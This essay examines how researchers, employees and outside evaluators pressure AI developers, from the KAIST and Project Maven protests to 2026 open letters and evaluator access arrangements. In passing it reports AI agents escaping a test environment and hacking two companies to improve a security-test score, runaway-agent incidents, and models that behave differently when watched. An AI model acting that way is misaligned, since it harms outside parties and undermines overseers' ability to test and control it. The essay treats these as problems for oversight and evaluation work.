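In February 2018 the South Korean university KAIST opened a center for military AI with the weapons maker Hanwha Systems. That April, more than 50 researchers from about 30 countries announced that they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or join its projects. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales organized the boycott, and the signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers. They said they would end the boycott once KAIST's president promised that the center would not develop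 autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

The president, Sung-Chul Shin, gave that assurance almost immediately, and the researchers ended the boycott within a week. The demand was specific, the signers were hard to replace as collaborators, and they kept their promise to return. But Shin also said KAIST had never intended to build such weapons. If so, the researchers obtained a public promise without changing any plans. The center stayed open, and the researchers had no right to inspect its work.

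### Google and Project Maven

Google was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyze drone footage under a program called Project Maven. In the spring of 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the work and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

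This was a bigger concession than KAIST's because Google gave up real business. But the business was small relative to the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which was about $111 billion in 2017. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million, and leaked emails suggested the work might grow to $250 million a year, less than a quarter of 1 percent of that revenue. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would comply with the principles. It also said it lacked some of the required security approvals.

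The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. As with divestment, the employees' objections ended their own company's part in the work but did not stop it.

In February 2025, Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance, citing global competition and the need for democracies to lead in AI. The pledge had lasted six years and eight months. Employees had no way to enforce it, and by then they were probably in a weaker position to protest. Alphabet had announced 12,000 job cuts in 2023, and in 2024 Google fired about 50 people after protests over a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

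### The boycott of a journal

In 2018 more than 3,000 researchers pledged not to submit papers to, review for or edit *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that Springer Nature planned to launch in January 2019. The journal would charge for access, and the researchers wanted machine learning research to be free for both readers and authors.

The journal launched on time and has become one of the most cited in its field. Since 2021, authors have been able to pay a large fee to make their papers free to read, but the signers had also objected to author fees. The publisher could fill the journal with work by people who had not signed. A paper in a journal with *Nature* in its name can help a career, so each signer gave up a benefit that anyone who broke the pledge could gain.

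An earlier protest in the same field went better. In 2001, 40 editors of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned and supported a free alternative, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The new journal became a leading one, so researchers no longer needed *Machine Learning*, although it survived.

The size of the concession demanded explains the results of these cases better than the number of signers does. About 50 people succeeded at KAIST, while more than 3,000 failed against Springer Nature. KAIST had to issue a statement and Google had to give up a small contract, but Springer Nature would have had to run the journal without charging readers or authors. None of these cases shows that researchers could make a developer give up something central to its business.

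### Letters and departures in 2026

Employees at several AI companies objected when the Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping two limits on military use. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a statement, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI.

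The companies conceded little. OpenAI kept its Pentagon agreement but tightened the wording on surveillance, and by June the Pentagon was also testing Google's models. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the agreement on March 7. OpenAI had announced the new wording five days earlier, so her resignation cannot have caused the change.

The largest letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out in July and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to get a better score on a security test. The published letter soon listed 1,171 employees of frontier companies. A day after publication, Nolan (2026) reported more than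 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta, and by August 2 Willison (2026) reported 1,324.

The signers, who included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, addressed the government rather than their employers and did not refuse to do anything. They argued that competition keeps any company from slowing down alone. A walkout at one developer would do little about that problem, because its rivals could hire the people who left.

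OpenAI responded that the world might at some point need to slow AI development and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work on the tools, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic later reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators lasting access to its internal work, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

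These were changes in conduct, or at least promises of change, but the letter was probably not the main cause. Altman said the hacking incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). More incidents followed in August and September. The letter may have made it easier for executives to talk about slowing down by showing them that their own staff and their rivals' staff agreed.

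### Who is left when critics leave

The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organization's failings are often the first to leave, which weakens protest inside it. Suppose 20 of a developer's 100 safety researchers would object openly to a reckless release. If ten of those 20 resign, the share of objectors falls from 20 to 11 percent. If the developer then hires ten people who know why the others left and do not mind, it falls to 10 percent.

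xAI seems to fit this worry, but the evidence is poor. Half of its 12 founders had left by February 2026, and its grade in the *AI Safety Index* fell from D to F in July. These events are only a coincidence in time. One founder, Greg Yang, stepped back because of Lyme disease, and another, Igor Babuschkin, left to start an investment firm. Nothing suggests that the founders as a group had been holding up safety standards. DeepSeek's grade fell from D to F in the same edition.

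A closer example is OpenAI, where Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 as co-leader of the team on controlling very advanced AI, saying that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Ilya Sutskever, the other leader, had also just resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team that week. Leike went to Anthropic, so the field kept his skills, but OpenAI lost a senior critic and a dedicated team.

A company can also remove critics itself. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said that the three had broken rules on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. ABC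 News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers feared the company's messages about the firings had made others less willing to disagree openly. If they are right, the remaining staff may object less without having changed their opinions.

*Pacing the Frontier* is evidence against the strongest version of the worry. Two years after Leike's departure, developers still employed more than a thousand people who were willing to warn publicly that AI might outrun human control. But signing a letter that one's own chief scientist has signed takes less courage than opposing a release. An annual survey of the same staff about what they would object to would be better evidence.

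A departure can also draw attention to a problem. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on September 8 to protest what Coxon considered irresponsible AI development. According to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), the protest succeeded in getting attention. Resigning to get attention works best for the first few people who do it, because each later resignation is less newsworthy and leaves fewer critics inside.

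### The dispute over working with developers

The day after Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, joined the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI manages risk. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it did what the situation required, and said that joining did not mean he endorsed its safety practices.

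Some people who work with developers want to influence one particular decision. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described leaving a grant-making organization to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. The replaceability argument supports this choice if the next candidate would do the job worse.

Evaluators argue instead that they can learn some things only from inside a company. Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who refuses all cooperation can still test released models but cannot see how a company monitors unreleased ones.

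Critics reply that cooperation can make a developer look safer than it is. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its government examiners, a developer can stop inviting an evaluator. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees.

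Another objection is that the tests are becoming less useful. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher, warns that models increasingly recognize when people are watching them, so future experiments will reveal little about how they would behave unobserved. More access would not solve that problem, although records of models' ordinary internal use might help. Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so it is too early to speak of "auditing" it.

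Much of the dispute depends on whether cooperation makes stronger rules less likely. Suppose a developer has a 10 percent chance of causing a serious accident, which embedded evaluators would cut to 8 percent and a strict law would cut to 2 percent. Without the evaluators, the law has a 40 percent chance of passing, so the overall risk is 6.8 percent. With them, the overall risk is lower only if the law's chance of passing stays above 20 percent. If the evaluators' presence reassures lawmakers and the law's chance falls to 10 percent, the overall risk rises to 7.4 percent.

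Nobody has measured this effect, but the evaluators have not been especially reassuring so far. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has testified in the US Senate about misaligned AI, and METR's findings on Anthropic were more worrying than the company's public account.

### What evaluators obtained

Earlier in 2026, METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave it their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning and a wide range of private information. In return, METR let any company leave the study without the public finding out, at any point before that company approved the use of its private information. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the need for good relationships with companies affected the study's design and smaller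 decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions.

These terms were still better than earlier ones, under which companies had to approve some of METR's reports before publication. They improved again in the autumn, at least at Anthropic. The table compares Anthropic's autumn arrangement with two of OpenAI's. The details of Anthropic's arrangement come from its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026).

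| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Team | Six people | Six people | People OpenAI has approved |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected safety tests and past transcripts |
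| Limits on publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in set categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Can explain the limits publicly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also names METR, which will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

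Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant further access, although Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI declined. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the program but judged that it fell short of Altman's pledge. Some former OpenAI safety researchers called the conditions unacceptable.

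METR's first results from Anthropic show both the value and the limits of access. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. METR read the private version of that report, in which Anthropic wrote that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The public would probably not have learned this without someone inside the company.

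Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that, for this assessment, the company could redact any non-public information. That permission went beyond the categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know that evidence was removed but have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

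The evaluators got this access partly because they were cooperative and partly because the developers were under pressure. Anthropic had made its pledge after a summer of incidents with runaway agents, Altman then matched it, and both companies joined a White House accord on working with outside evaluators. METR and Apollo were able to benefit from that pressure because they had cooperated with developers. An evaluator that had refused to deal with developers for years would probably have been less likely to be chosen.

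### Whether a threat to leave would improve the terms

An evaluator that might walk out could ask for more. Suppose Transluce wants to publish results on internal-only models, and OpenAI expects publication to help competitors and cost it $20 million. If a public walkout would cost OpenAI $100 million in lost trust, OpenAI should agree if it thinks refusing would raise the chance of a walkout by more than 20 percentage points.

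METR is well placed to make such a threat. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It can also do useful work without a developer's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models done without the companies' cooperation. Goodfire has shown that it can say no to OpenAI, if The Information is right that Goodfire turned down OpenAI's interest in a takeover worth more than $5 billion.

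Evaluators may still find it hard to make the threat believable. Those who care a great deal about harm have trouble promising to leave a bad company, just as investors with the same concern have trouble promising to buy shares in a reformed one. If METR thinks that its presence makes a disaster less likely, Anthropic can expect it to stay even on poor terms. Apollo argued in September that meaningful testing requires the same access an employee has, then accepted narrower access at OpenAI in November. Apollo may have judged correctly that a limited pilot was the best way to get more access later, but OpenAI also learned that Apollo would accept less than it had asked for.

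Developers can replace evaluators too. Anthropic already works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to other organizations. If METR left, the company could still say it had independent evaluators, and few customers would notice the change. Leaving would therefore be most effective if the evaluator published its reasons and others refused to take its place on the same terms.

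Evaluators could base such a refusal on AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's published standard for minimum operating conditions, which Transluce will use to report on its conditions at OpenAI. If the leading evaluators announced in advance that they would not work below a stated minimum, a developer would have fewer respected alternatives, and each evaluator would find it harder to back down. They would need legal advice first, since competition law can restrict joint refusals by service providers as well as by cloud companies.

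A threat to leave could also backfire, because a developer with no legal duty to admit evaluators might let them go and choose a more compliant firm, or none. The risk is smaller when the developer has made a public promise, as Altman has, because a walkout would draw attention to the broken promise. Evaluators could reduce the risk further by asking for one specific improvement at the end of a pilot instead of walking out in the middle. Transluce will have that opportunity in early 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to begin a fuller assessment whose terms they have not yet settled.
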